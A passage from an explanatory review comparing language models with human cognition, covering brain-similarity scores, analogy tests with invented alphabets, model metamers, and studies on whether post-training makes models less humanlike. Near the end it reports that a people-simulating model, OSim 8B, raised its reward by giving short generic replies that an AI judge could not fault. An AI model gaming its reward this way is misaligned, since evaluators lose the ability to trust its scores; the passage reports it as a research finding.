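Model A's distances correlate with the brain's at 0.99, although the two use different units. Model B encodes only whether a word names an animal or a vehicle, so it cannot distinguish a dog from a cat, yet it still scores 0.97. A high score may therefore reflect one obvious distinction that almost any system would make.

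The other common method, linear prediction, tries to predict the brain signal directly. For each recording site, researchers look for weights *w* that make

> predicted signal = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + constant

as close as possible to the recorded signal, where each *a* is one of the model's activations. They choose the weights using some of the sentences or pictures and then test the predictions on others. In a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, GPT-2 predicted people's brain responses best of 43 language models, and its scores came close to the noise ceiling on three datasets.

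Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, summarise this and similar findings but warn that simple properties such as sentence length or word frequency can inflate the scores. If longer sentences produce stronger brain signals and some of the model's activations also track sentence length, the weights can draw on those activations alone. The model will then predict brain signals well even if it processes meaning in a completely different way from the brain.

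### Brain activity during abstract reasoning

Pinier and colleagues chose an abstract reasoning task partly to avoid this problem. Twenty-five people saw rows of icons that followed one of eight patterns, such as ABCDDCBA, and chose the missing last icon from four options. The experiment had 400 puzzles over five sessions, although five people left early. The researchers tracked eye movements, recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes, and averaged the signals that followed each look at an icon. Eight open language models received the same puzzles with words in place of icons.

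People got 82% right. The three largest models, each with about 70 billion parameters, got between 75% and 82%, and the other five got less than 40%. The patterns' difficulty for the most accurate model correlated only weakly with their difficulty for people (r = 0.27), but the correlation was much stronger for the other two large models (about 0.70).

For each model, the researchers chose the layer whose activations best separated the eight patterns, usually one near the middle of the model. They averaged the activations for each pattern, calculated the distance between each of the 28 pairs of patterns, and correlated these distances with the corresponding ones in people's brain signals. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.25 and averaged 0.21.

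The abstract calls these correlations moderate, but a correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the distances. None of the correlations was statistically significant. When the researchers shuffled the data 10,000 times, a match at least this good arose by chance about 16% of the time on average. They argue that the test may be too strict with only eight patterns, and that noisy scalp recordings and the small number of participants could hide a real resemblance.

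Their other evidence is that the models matched these signals better than signals recorded around the button press (−0.05 on average) or during rest (−0.09). This difference was highly significant, but the test treated the eight models as separate observations, even though all eight were compared with the same people's recordings. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the difference would hold for a new group of people.

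The narrow range of the scores is also a problem. Models that failed most of the puzzles resembled the brain signals about as much as models that nearly matched people, so the resemblance does not seem to depend on the ability to solve the task. In vision, CORnet-S scored well on brain similarity but made errors unlike people's.

### Does the mechanism have to match?

Some philosophers would say that a mismatch with the brain does not matter much. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain could not be a particular state of the human brain, because an octopus, with a very different nervous system, can presumably feel pain too. Jerry Fodor argued similarly in 1974 that economic laws apply to payments in coins, banknotes and cheques, although these have nothing interesting in common physically. The idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state or carry out the same process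 is called multiple realizability.

Critics such as William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale reply that the argument depends on describing brains in much more detail than minds. If brain states are described as broadly as pain is, they may look alike across species.

Multiple realizability means only that the same process can run on different hardware, so Haiku could add as people do even though it runs on silicon. But adding without a carry is a different procedure from the school method, so someone who claims that Haiku follows the steps of that method cannot dismiss the missing carry as a hardware detail.

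The reverse inference, from matching behaviour to a shared mechanism, can fail, as the two sorting programs illustrated. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper by the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, examines such arguments. One common version is that if a model works like the brain, it will match people's behaviour or brain activity, and since it does match, it works like the brain. This is a fallacy, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet, when somebody may have washed it.

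A defender can answer that scientists rarely claim this kind of proof, and that a match can still make a shared mechanism more likely. The size of the increase depends on whether other mechanisms would also match. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model works like people, and that such a model would pass a certain test 90% of the time. If models that work differently would pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the researcher's estimate only to 22%. If they would pass 10% of the time, the estimate rises to 69%. The four-word example is like the first case, since a model that could only distinguish animals from vehicles passed easily.

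Another view is that a model's mechanism has to match the human one only at the level the claim is about. Marr's levels are one way to draw these distinctions. A model used to forecast survey results only has to give the right answers, but a model used to study brain damage by disabling some of its parts needs parts that correspond to the brain's.

This is a sensible rule, but claims about behaviour often depend on the mechanism more than they seem to. Calling a model's answers humanlike usually implies that its answers to new questions will be humanlike too, which depends partly on the mechanism. For example, Llama-3.1-8B makes most of its mistakes in month arithmetic when the answer passes December and it has to turn a total like 14 back into a month. Someone who knew only that its other answers were correct would have had little reason to expect this.

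Researchers can investigate a model's mechanism far more freely than a person's. They can replace one remembered sum in Haiku and run the same sentence again with everything else unchanged. In people, they depend on injuries, brief stimulation of the brain, or patients who already have electrodes implanted for medical reasons, and none of these can swap 6 + 9 for 9 + 9. Most comparisons of mechanism therefore still rely on response times, mistakes and what people say about their thinking for the human side. Outside researchers can study a model's mechanism only if they have access to the model. Pinier and colleagues found that three leading commercial models solved at least 99% of their puzzles, but the team could not compare these models with the brain recordings because the companies had not released them.

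## Designing tests that separate human from non-human strategies

A system can be humanlike on one measure and not on another. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 36 + 59 right and explains the sum as a schoolchild would, but it computes the answer another way. A high score on one measure can therefore come from a strategy that people don't use, and a good test has to reveal that strategy.

### How a high score can hide a different strategy

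Different strategies give the same answer to most questions. Some people think every fourth year is a leap year, while others know that century years count only if they are divisible by 400. The two rules agree about every year from 1901 to 2099, and in any 400-year span they disagree about only three. A test that asked about 100 of those 400 years, picked at random, would have a 42% chance of including none of the three.

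A test that is too easy also does little to separate strategies. If two solvers each get 97 of 100 items right, their results must match on at least 94 of them, whatever strategies they use.

Difficult items can also lower the scores of people and programs alike. Suppose a program copies words and gets each letter wrong 2% of the time. It copies about 92% of four-letter words correctly but only 78% of twelve-letter words. People misspell long words more often too, so over a long list the program's accuracy would correlate with theirs. But people make mistakes on silent letters and doubled consonants, while the program is equally likely to get any letter wrong.

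A flexible model fitted to human data can match the data without capturing the process that produced them. Suppose people choose the riskier of two gambles 20%, 35%, 60% and 50% of the time as its prize rises from level 1 to level 4. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all four points exactly. For level 5, the same curve predicts that −40% of people will choose the riskier gamble. Centaur, which was trained on millions of human choices, is a much better model than the cubic curve, but it also behaved implausibly in unfamiliar conditions.

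Language models also have the advantage of learning from text that people wrote, so they can repeat what people usually say about a problem. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023) compared five language models with people on two kinds of question. Asked which objects go together, the models generally put the ruler with the compass, and they were almost as good as people at spotting such associations. They did worse than people at choosing an unusual object that would do a job, such as a teapot whose round bottom can be traced to draw a circle without a compass. GPT-4 scored 83.3% on the associations and 75.9% on the tools, while GPT-3.5 scored 73.1% and 58.9%.

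### Choosing items on which strategies disagree

To tell candidate strategies apart, a test needs items on which they give different answers. A single question about the year 1900 separates the two leap-year rules. The problem 52 − 38 separates Ana's faulty subtraction from Ben's, but 52 − 37 does not.

Suppose people use strategy H on a 100-item test, and a model uses strategy N. The two strategies give the same answer on 95 items, and 85 of those answers are right. On the other five, H is always right and N is always wrong.

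| Items | Strategy H | Strategy N |
|---|---|---|
| 95 on which they agree | 85 right | 85 right |
| 5 on which they disagree | 5 right | 0 right |
| All 100 | 90% | 85% |

Two strategies that agree on 95 of 100 items can differ by at most 5 points on the whole test, but by as much as 100 points on the five items where they disagree. If the human strategy H scores 90% and the model scores 85%, their error consistency is 0.77, so even a comparison of individual errors would make the model look very humanlike. The 95% confidence interval for the model's score runs from roughly 77% to 91%, which includes H's score.

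Real solvers also deviate from their strategies. Suppose a solver follows its strategy on 90% of items and gives the other strategy's answer on the rest. If the model gives N's answer on four of the five critical items and H's answer on one, these results are 9³, or 729, times as likely if it uses N as if it uses H. The other 95 items don't help distinguish the strategies, because both predict the same answers to them. Adding items at random would improve the test slowly, since only about one in 20 would help.

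Answers that fit N better than H do not establish that the solver uses N, because a third strategy could give the same answers on all five items. Critical items also tend to be unusual, so a model that fails them may still behave like a person nearly all the time. A report should therefore give results for both critical and ordinary items, because readers may want to forecast ordinary behaviour.

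When the candidates are computer models, researchers can automatically generate test items that distinguish them. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes creating images that two models of human vision classify differently, then showing them to people. People's answers cannot agree with both models, so they must count against at least one. Researchers don't need to decide the correct labels beforehand, because they judge the models by how closely they match people's answers.

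### The letter-string dispute

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies as a small, controlled setting for studying how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m, because the last letter advances by one in the alphabet.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave such problems to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023). GPT-3 did better on average, with an odds ratio of 1.76, which means it would solve about 64% of problems that students solved half the time. Problems that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3 (r = 0.7 across 41 kinds of problem). Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that GPT-3 had acquired the ability to solve a broad range of analogy problems without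 any training on them.

With the ordinary alphabet, however, a solver that works out the relation and a model that has simply seen many alphabetical sequences would often give the same answer. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, distinguished the two with an invented alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and made some steps two letters long. If x y l k changes to x y l b, then t n j r should change to t n j a.

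The 121 undergraduates who took this test kept scoring well, but GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six problem types. It did better on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting a jumbled string, which never require a letter that isn't already in the string. Hodel and West also questioned the correlation between how hard the problems were for people and for GPT-3. People may write about easy analogies more often than hard ones, so a model that relied on its training text would also do worse on the hard ones.

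*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, made a similar criticism in 2024. According to the review *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), Lewis and Mitchell tested 136 people and three GPT models on shuffled alphabets and strings of symbols, and the people did significantly better than every model.

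Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. Finding the letter two places after another in an unfamiliar alphabet requires keeping track of positions in a list, which language models did badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Given q a h v → q a h m, for example, it used code to find that the last letter had moved from position 15 to 17 in the alphabet. It then looked up the letter two places after the f in k w b f and correctly answered k w b t.

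With code, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 problems (58%), about as many as people did. In the published version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 solved 21.7% without code, and that the code-running version solved 22.5% when told not to use code. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning helped, but it still did worse than people. GPT-4 also correctly identified the distance between two letters in the invented alphabet only 10.8% of the time, which supports the explanation about counting. The version with code did about equally well with a new alphabet, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

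Many of the errors followed a valid alternative rule. In one problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, which puts the letters in the order of the invented alphabet. The solver then has to change h r q a j. Sorting gives j r q a h, but someone who thinks the rule is to swap the second and fourth letters will answer h a q r j. Errors of this kind made up 38% of GPT-4's total and 39% of people's in Lewis and Mitchell's data. The problem separates the two rules only because its designers scrambled the target differently from the example. If the target had been j a q r h, both rules would have given the same answer.

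The reply is a fairly strong defence of GPT-4's competence at analogies, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 solves them as people do. Webb and colleagues accept that running code is not a humanlike way to count letters, though they argue that people also turn unfamiliar problems into familiar ones, as GPT-4 did by converting letters to numbers.

### Moving the blank

Later in 2024, Lewis and Mitchell reported a larger set of tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. On the simplest letter strings, averaged over ordinary, shuffled and symbol alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 got 49% and GPT-4 got 45%. People's accuracy stayed roughly constant as the alphabet changed, while the models' accuracy dropped. When problems combined three complications, such as a reversed order or doubled letters, people got 26% and the models between 8% and 20%. Changing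 the alphabet made little difference to people or models on these problems, so a test can fail to separate solvers by being too hard as well as by being too easy.

Another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests is harder to explain by counting. Webb and colleagues had also designed digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers in which the bottom-right cell was always missing. Lewis and Mitchell moved the missing cell to a random position, and in a separate test replaced the digits with symbols.

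| | Blank at bottom right | Blank in a random position | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 was about 10 points ahead of people on the original puzzles and 29 points behind them when the blank moved. It could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it seems to have understood the format. It may have done better with the blank last because the solver then only has to continue the text, which language models are trained to do. Repeating the original test cannot reveal this problem. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, confirmed the original digit-matrix effects with another model, Mixtral-8x7B, but used the same materials.

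Lewis and Mitchell also noticed an order effect in Webb and colleagues' data on story analogies. GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. It was right on 16 of 18 problems when the correct story came first, and on 11 of 18 when it came second. In Lewis and Mitchell's own experiments, the order affected GPT-4 but not people.

Newer models have done better on the ordinary alphabet, but their performance still drops more than people's when the alphabet changes. In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), GPT-4o did about as well as adults on letter strings from the Latin alphabet, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came close. But every model did worse on Greek letters and worse still on symbols, while adults' and children's scores stayed about the same across all three.

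These models are from 2024, and the 2026 review still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's results for letter strings. Reasoning models might do much better, since they can write out positions one by one. But they may not be robust, since GPT-5.2 did worse on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when symbols replaced the digits.

### Images that only the network recognises

Choosing critical items requires some idea of what the non-human strategy might be. Researchers with access to a network's activations can avoid guessing by searching for inputs that the network treats as the same, then checking whether people do too.

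Two stimuli are metamers if they differ physically but an observer cannot tell them apart, such as two different mixtures of light that look the same colour. Networks have metamers too. If one stage of a network passes on only the sum of two pixels' brightness, values of 3 and 5 have the same effect as 0 and 8, and no later stage can recover the difference.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated such images for real networks. They recorded the activations that a photograph produced at one stage of the network, then gradually adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. Since each later stage depends on the one before it, the network gave the adjusted noise the same label as the photograph.

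People sorted the resulting images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They could usually recognise images that matched an early stage of a network, but they did little better than chance on images that matched the last stages, and many of those images looked like noise. This happened with all ten of the standard image networks in the first experiments, even the three that had ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of how well networks predict brain activity. Similarly, two networks that recognise spoken words identified words in sounds that people heard as noise.

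Feather and colleagues found that neither training networks without category labels nor training them to rely less on texture made much difference at the last stages. Adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly find tiny changes to an image that fool the network and train it to give the right label anyway, helped more. It made the metamers significantly easier to recognise, but those from late stages remained much harder to recognise than ordinary photographs.

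The test is lenient, because people only had to recognise the object, not find the two images identical. Failing it is good evidence that a network ignores differences that people use. Passing would show less, since a network could share people's tolerance for irrelevant changes and still lack other human abilities. A failure is also weak evidence of how the network handles ordinary photographs, which look nothing like these images.

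When people failed to recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually failed too, which suggests that each network has its own peculiarities. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. It again found that late-stage metamers of single networks were unrecognisable, but images that matched several networks at once could look natural. Matching several networks presumably removes each one's peculiarities and leaves what the task requires.

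The results also depend on how the images are generated. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search that finds images further from the original photograph than metamers are. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far better than they recognised metamers. A network can therefore treat both recognisable and unrecognisable images as equivalent to the same photograph, so a metamer shows only some of what the network ignores. This comparison is weaker evidence about people because the judges were networks. It also doesn't remove the original discrepancy, since a network with human tolerances should not treat the noise images as equivalent to the photograph.

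### When a low score hides a similarity

A test can also make two solvers look more different than they are because they have different senses or receive different formats or instructions. Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer: putting humanlike limits on the machine, putting machinelike limits on people, and adapting the task to each.

People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, while an image classifier usually receives a picture that is sharp all over. Blurring the edges of the classifier's pictures would give it a humanlike limit. Researchers can also give people a machine's limit by making them choose from the classifier's list of labels. Some classifiers label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", which seems absurd to a person who would call them noise, but a person restricted to the same list might sometimes pick the same label.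 Researchers can also adapt the task by giving each solver a different version, as the infant researchers did when they timed babies' gaze instead of asking them about gravity.

With language models, the instructions themselves can be an obstacle. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) is about tests that require something besides the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a test of English grammar might ask a small model which of two sentences is grammatical, but the model then also has to understand the question and follow the answer format. A researcher could instead compare the probabilities that the model gives the two sentences. If it gives "The keys are here" 100 times the probability of "The keys is here", it has learned something about agreement, even if it answers the direct question wrongly.

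The letter-string dispute is also about what a fair test would be. GPT-4 answering immediately is like a person with no time to count along the alphabet, and GPT-4 running code is like a person with a computer. The human participants had no computer, but they could look at the invented alphabet and count, so the closest match to their conditions is probably GPT-4 writing out its reasoning. It did better that way than when answering immediately, but still clearly worse than people (p = 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup>).

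## Judging whether post-training makes models less humanlike

Binz and colleagues, some of whom had earlier built Centaur, titled their 2026 paper *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Testing that claim requires specifying the tasks, the people, whether to compare models with the average person or with individuals, and whether to compare answers, steps or mechanisms. The paper specifies these in its methods, not its title, and researchers who made other choices have reached the opposite conclusion.

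### Predicting the answers in Psych-201

Binz and colleagues publicly asked researchers to contribute data from psychology experiments. The resulting collection, Psych-201, holds 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments and is about 3.5 times as large as Psych-101, the collection used to train Centaur. In one experiment, people saw compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the word existed and another if it didn't.

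Few of the experiments test problem solving in the usual sense. Of the roughly 110 studies that are new since Psych-101, about a third concern learning from rewards, often in slot-machine games, and only about ten concern reasoning.

Binz and colleagues set aside a tenth of the participants in each dataset, up to 100, and used them to test models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, whose developers release both base and post-trained versions. Some post-trained versions were trained to follow users' requests (instruction tuning), some to reason step by step, and some to handle images. As with Centaur, each model predicted a person's next response from the session so far, and the researchers averaged the negative log-likelihoods. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version.

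The table shows the loss of fit as Cohen's *d*, an effect size where a higher number means a bigger loss. The last three rows come from The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news article that reproduces one of the study's charts.

| Post-trained versions compared with their base models | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.11 |
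| Reasoning training | 0.14 |
| Vision training | 0.07 |
| Instruction tuning in Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Instruction tuning in Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Instruction tuning in Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Instruction tuning in Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |
| Language experiments | 0.18 |
| Reasoning experiments | 0.12 |
| Economic games | 0.06 |

Binz and colleagues offer an explanation for the two kinds of experiment with the largest losses. Base models are models of human language, so they should predict people well on language tasks. They may also pick up the shortcuts and biases that shape human reasoning, and later training for correct answers may overwrite them.

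The base models got better at predicting people from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5, so the gap between them and the assistants would have grown even if the assistants' predictions had not changed. The growing gap therefore doesn't show by itself that the assistants got worse, and it has been measured in only one family of models.

### How small these effects are

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Binz and colleagues calculated it separately for each experiment and then averaged the results, so a small experiment counts as much as a large one.

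Suppose that in one experiment the base model has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.60, the post-trained model has 0.67, and the standard deviation is 0.50. Then *d* is 0.07 / 0.50, or 0.14, which is the same as the average for reasoning training and below the 0.2 that the usual rule of thumb counts as small. The typical probability that the model gives to the person's actual choice falls from about 55% to 51%. If we drew one score at random from each model, the post-trained model's would be worse about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ.

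A loss of this size can still matter to someone who forecasts long sequences of choices. Over 100 choices, a difference of 0.07 per choice adds up to 7, so the base model gives the person's whole sequence a probability about 1,100 times as high as the post-trained model does. The conversion also depends on the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.20 instead of 0.50, the same *d* would mean a drop from 55% to only 53%. The effect sizes are therefore evidence that the loss is consistent, but a forecaster can't work out the loss in accuracy from them alone.

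### Confidence and format

Post-training tends to make a model's answers less varied, which could explain the result even if the model still favours the same answer. Suppose 60% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 60% has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.67. If training raises that probability to 90%, the score worsens to 0.98, although the model's preferred answer still matches the choice of 60% of people.

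Binz and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on experiments with a fixed set of options, counting how often the option a model favoured was the one the person chose. Extra confidence alone would not have lowered accuracy, but accuracy fell, so training must have changed which option the models favoured at least sometimes. Extra confidence may still account for part of the loss of human likeness.

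They also checked whether the format mattered. Developers usually train assistants on conversations with special markers around each message, and the main results leave those markers out. The assistants did even worse with the markers, especially the Qwen3 models, so the missing markers don't explain their poor results.

### Earlier verdicts in both directions

Some earlier researchers had concluded that post-training makes models *more* humanlike. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, by Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, compared three versions of GPT-3 on language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is acceptable. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, also credited training on human feedback with bringing models closer to human behaviour. Three of its four authors, Julian Coda-Forno, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, later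 co-authored the 2026 paper.

The models had changed in the meantime, and *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) shows how much that can matter. The researchers gave 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, questions that tempt the reader into a quick wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the solver has to say when the cave was half full. Many people halve the number and say 30 days, but the right answer is 59, because the colony doubles on the last day.

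The smallest models mostly gave answers that the traps couldn't explain, such as "a lot". As the models grew, they began to understand the questions and fall for the traps, and the largest GPT-3 models fell for them far more often than people did. Then the errors almost disappeared. The table shows results on 150 questions of this type.

| | Tempting wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
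| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The same thing happened with questions that contain a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). GPT-3-davinci-003 identified the error 18% of the time, and ChatGPT-4 88% of the time.

Hagendorff and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, because OpenAI had released little information about the models. Their study is therefore weaker evidence about post-training than a comparison between a base model and its own post-trained version. It does suggest why the early verdicts were favourable. A model has to follow a question before it can make a humanlike mistake on it, so training that teaches it to follow questions will first make it more like people, and later training can then remove the mistakes.

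*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still tended to show a human bias when judging how common words are. But in nearly every condition they beat people on a logic task that usually exposes a bias towards confirming evidence.

### Would experts also look less humanlike?

Psych-201 contains data from whoever took part in the original experiments. Skilled people also answer reasoning tasks differently from the average participant, so a model could fit the group less well because it has become more like the group's best members, as in the invented example of novices and experts.

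In a simplified example, everyone answers the bat question with either 30 or 59. A base model gives the right answer a probability of 40%, and an assistant gives it 95%. To show how this affects the measure that Binz and colleagues used, the table lists each model's average negative log-likelihood for an ordinary group, in which 40% of people answer correctly, and a skilled group, in which 95% do. Lower values mean a better fit.

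| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group | 0.67 | 1.82 |
| Skilled group | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The same two models appear in each row, but the assistant predicts the ordinary group worse than the other model does and the skilled group better.

There is some evidence that this happens with real questions. People who do well on the kind of question Hagendorff and colleagues used also tend to do well on other tests of careful reasoning and general mental ability. The claim that the assistants in Psych-201 moved towards skilled people is only an inference, since Binz and colleagues did not report results by participants' skill. The data include many participants' education levels, so researchers could at least check this roughly.

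This explanation fits the language experiments less well, and they showed the biggest loss. In some of them, people say which word comes to mind after another, or how similar two words are. These tasks have no right answers for an expert to know, so an assistant whose answers become less like ordinary people's is probably not answering more like an expert.

### Choosing different tasks

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. It used 10,050 decisions by people playing repeated games, such as bargaining over a sum of money or deciding whether to trust a seller, and measured how strongly each model's probabilities correlated with the players' choices. The correlation was stronger for the base model in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons.

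The post-trained models won 57 comparisons to 14 in games that people play only once, and 62 to 28 in choices between two gambles. The result reversed even within a single bargaining game, where the post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round but the base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues think that post-training pushes models towards what people approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, and towards textbook solutions. In one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Post-trained models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than base models' predictions. Once a game has a history, players retaliate, bluff and build reputations, and the base models predict this better.

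This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiments did not test it directly. The players in the repeated games also played against language models instead of other people, although most did not know it. Counting wins also gives large model families much more weight than small ones, and Qwen alone supplied 97 of the 235 comparisons.

The results may help explain why economic games showed the smallest loss in the study by Binz and colleagues. Psych-201 includes both the repeated two-player games and the one-shot games that Shapira and colleagues used. If post-training worsens predictions for repeated games and improves them for one-shot games, an average over both would be near zero. Nobody has published that breakdown, so this too is an inference.

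### Individuals, groups and the way of asking

Binz and colleagues scored predictions of one person's responses at a time. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict how a whole group would answer questions from 20 datasets on subjects such as moral dilemmas and economic choices. A score of 100 means the model matched the group's answers exactly, and 0 means it did no better than assuming an equal split. If 70% of people would switch a runaway train to another track and a model predicts 60%, its error is half that of an equal split, so it scores about 50.

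On this measure, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6 and its base version 13.3. In the study by Binz and colleagues, the base version predicted people better than any other model they tested.

The studies differ in how they got answers from the models as well as in the choice between groups and individuals. Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly, as Binz and colleagues did, but asked the instruction-tuned models to write down percentages because they found this worked much better for those models. An assistant may be able to state that 70% of people would divert the train even if its own next-word probabilities are far from 70% and 30%. It would then be predicting people's choices without choosing as they do, so the two studies may have measured different abilities.

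Instruction tuning helped on questions where most people agreed and hurt on questions that divided them. Hu and colleagues attribute this to tuning making models better at following the question but also narrowing the range of their answers. The advantage of tuning tended to disappear below about 10 billion parameters, and some small base models beat their tuned versions.

Giving models information about a person made little difference to how well they predicted that person's choices. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before the transcript, covering age, education, nationality and sometimes clinical diagnoses. The effect (*d*) ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 and stayed close to zero even in experiments on how behaviour changes with age. One possible reason is that a model already has the person's earlier choices, which may predict the next one better than age does.

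### What the choices reveal about steps

Binz and colleagues scored only the responses people gave, so their averages are evidence about output match. Individual answers can sometimes be evidence about steps. Someone who answers 30 to the bat question has probably halved 60, and a model that never answers 30 is probably not taking that shortcut. But the answer 59 is compatible with several methods, and an average over hundreds of experiments cannot distinguish between them. The researchers also didn't look inside the models, so their result isn't evidence about mechanism.

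The method also measured the probability of the person's response immediately, so reasoning models had to answer without writing a trace, which is not how people normally use them. It is unclear whether a trace would have improved the predictions. In SimBench, letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet think first slightly lowered its score, from 40.8 to 39.5. In *MIMESIS* (2026), models trained to play the part of a user scored 1.5 to 1.8 points higher when they reasoned first.

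Measuring effort by the length of a model's working can favour models whose choices have come to match people's less well. A base model that answers in one word writes the same amount for easy and hard questions, so its measured effort cannot track anyone's effort across them. GPT-3-davinci-003 answered the bat question with just "30 days", while 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers to such questions included some working. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers encourages longer working where it helps, which will often be on the problems that take people longer.

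The first part of this argument follows from how the measure works. Some evidence supports the second part, since models that learned only by copying other models' traces matched people's effort less well, but the difference between the two kinds of model could have other causes. Nobody seems to have measured both choices and effort in the same pairs of base and post-trained models. The claim that a single course of training makes a model less like people in its choices and more like them in its effort is therefore an inference.

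### Training models to predict people

The models that lost fit in Psych-201 had been trained to be useful assistants, to reason correctly or to handle images, and none of these goals requires predicting what people do. Centaur was also trained further after its base stage, but to predict human choices. When Binz and colleagues tested it on Psych-201 experiments that were not in its training data, its fit improved by a *d* of 0.28, twice the size of the average loss from reasoning training. The standard error was 0.10, so the true improvement could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.5. Some of the new experiments may also closely resemble those Centaur was trained on, since both collections contain many slot-machine games. This was another test of prediction, so it does not address the dispute over whether Centaur behaves like a person when it plays unaided.

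Reinforcement learning can serve the same purpose. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on 13,102 choices between gambles. In one example, people could take $27 for certain or accept a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. About 71% took the gamble. The model wrote out its reasoning and then predicted the percentage who would take the gamble. Its reward was 1 minus the size of its error, so a prediction of 60% would have received a reward of 0.89.

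On 1,462 new problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning had an average squared error of 0.0148, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points. Two versions trained directly on the human answers, without reasoning, had errors of 0.0144 and 0.0155, and the three were statistically indistinguishable. The advantage of reinforcement learning was that the model also produced written explanations. These mostly consisted of comparisons of average payoffs and discussion of how much people dislike risk.

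To check whether the traces depended on the data, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of an imaginary player who always chooses the option with the higher average payoff. The traces shifted towards calculating payoffs, although they still sometimes mentioned risk aversion. The method failed with a weaker 2-billion-parameter model because it never learned to calculate the payoffs.

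Even a reasoning trace that predicts people's choices well may not describe the steps they take. A person offered $27 or a gamble decides which she wants, while this model estimates what percentage of people would choose each. Zhu and colleagues compare the training to learning to reason like a psychologist, which seems right, and a psychologist's account of a decision differs from the decision itself. They also think the method probably can't produce a theory that wasn't already in the model's training text.

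Rewards for imitating people can also go wrong. *OdysSim* (2026) describes OSim 8B, a model trained to simulate people. It averaged 64.6 on 23 benchmarks, compared with 26.9 for its base model, and beat an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size on all 23. But when another AI system judged its answers and deducted points for mistakes, the model could get a higher reward by giving short, generic replies that contained little to get wrong. A rising humanlikeness score would then partly measure how well the model had learned to satisfy the judge.

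### Wording the claim

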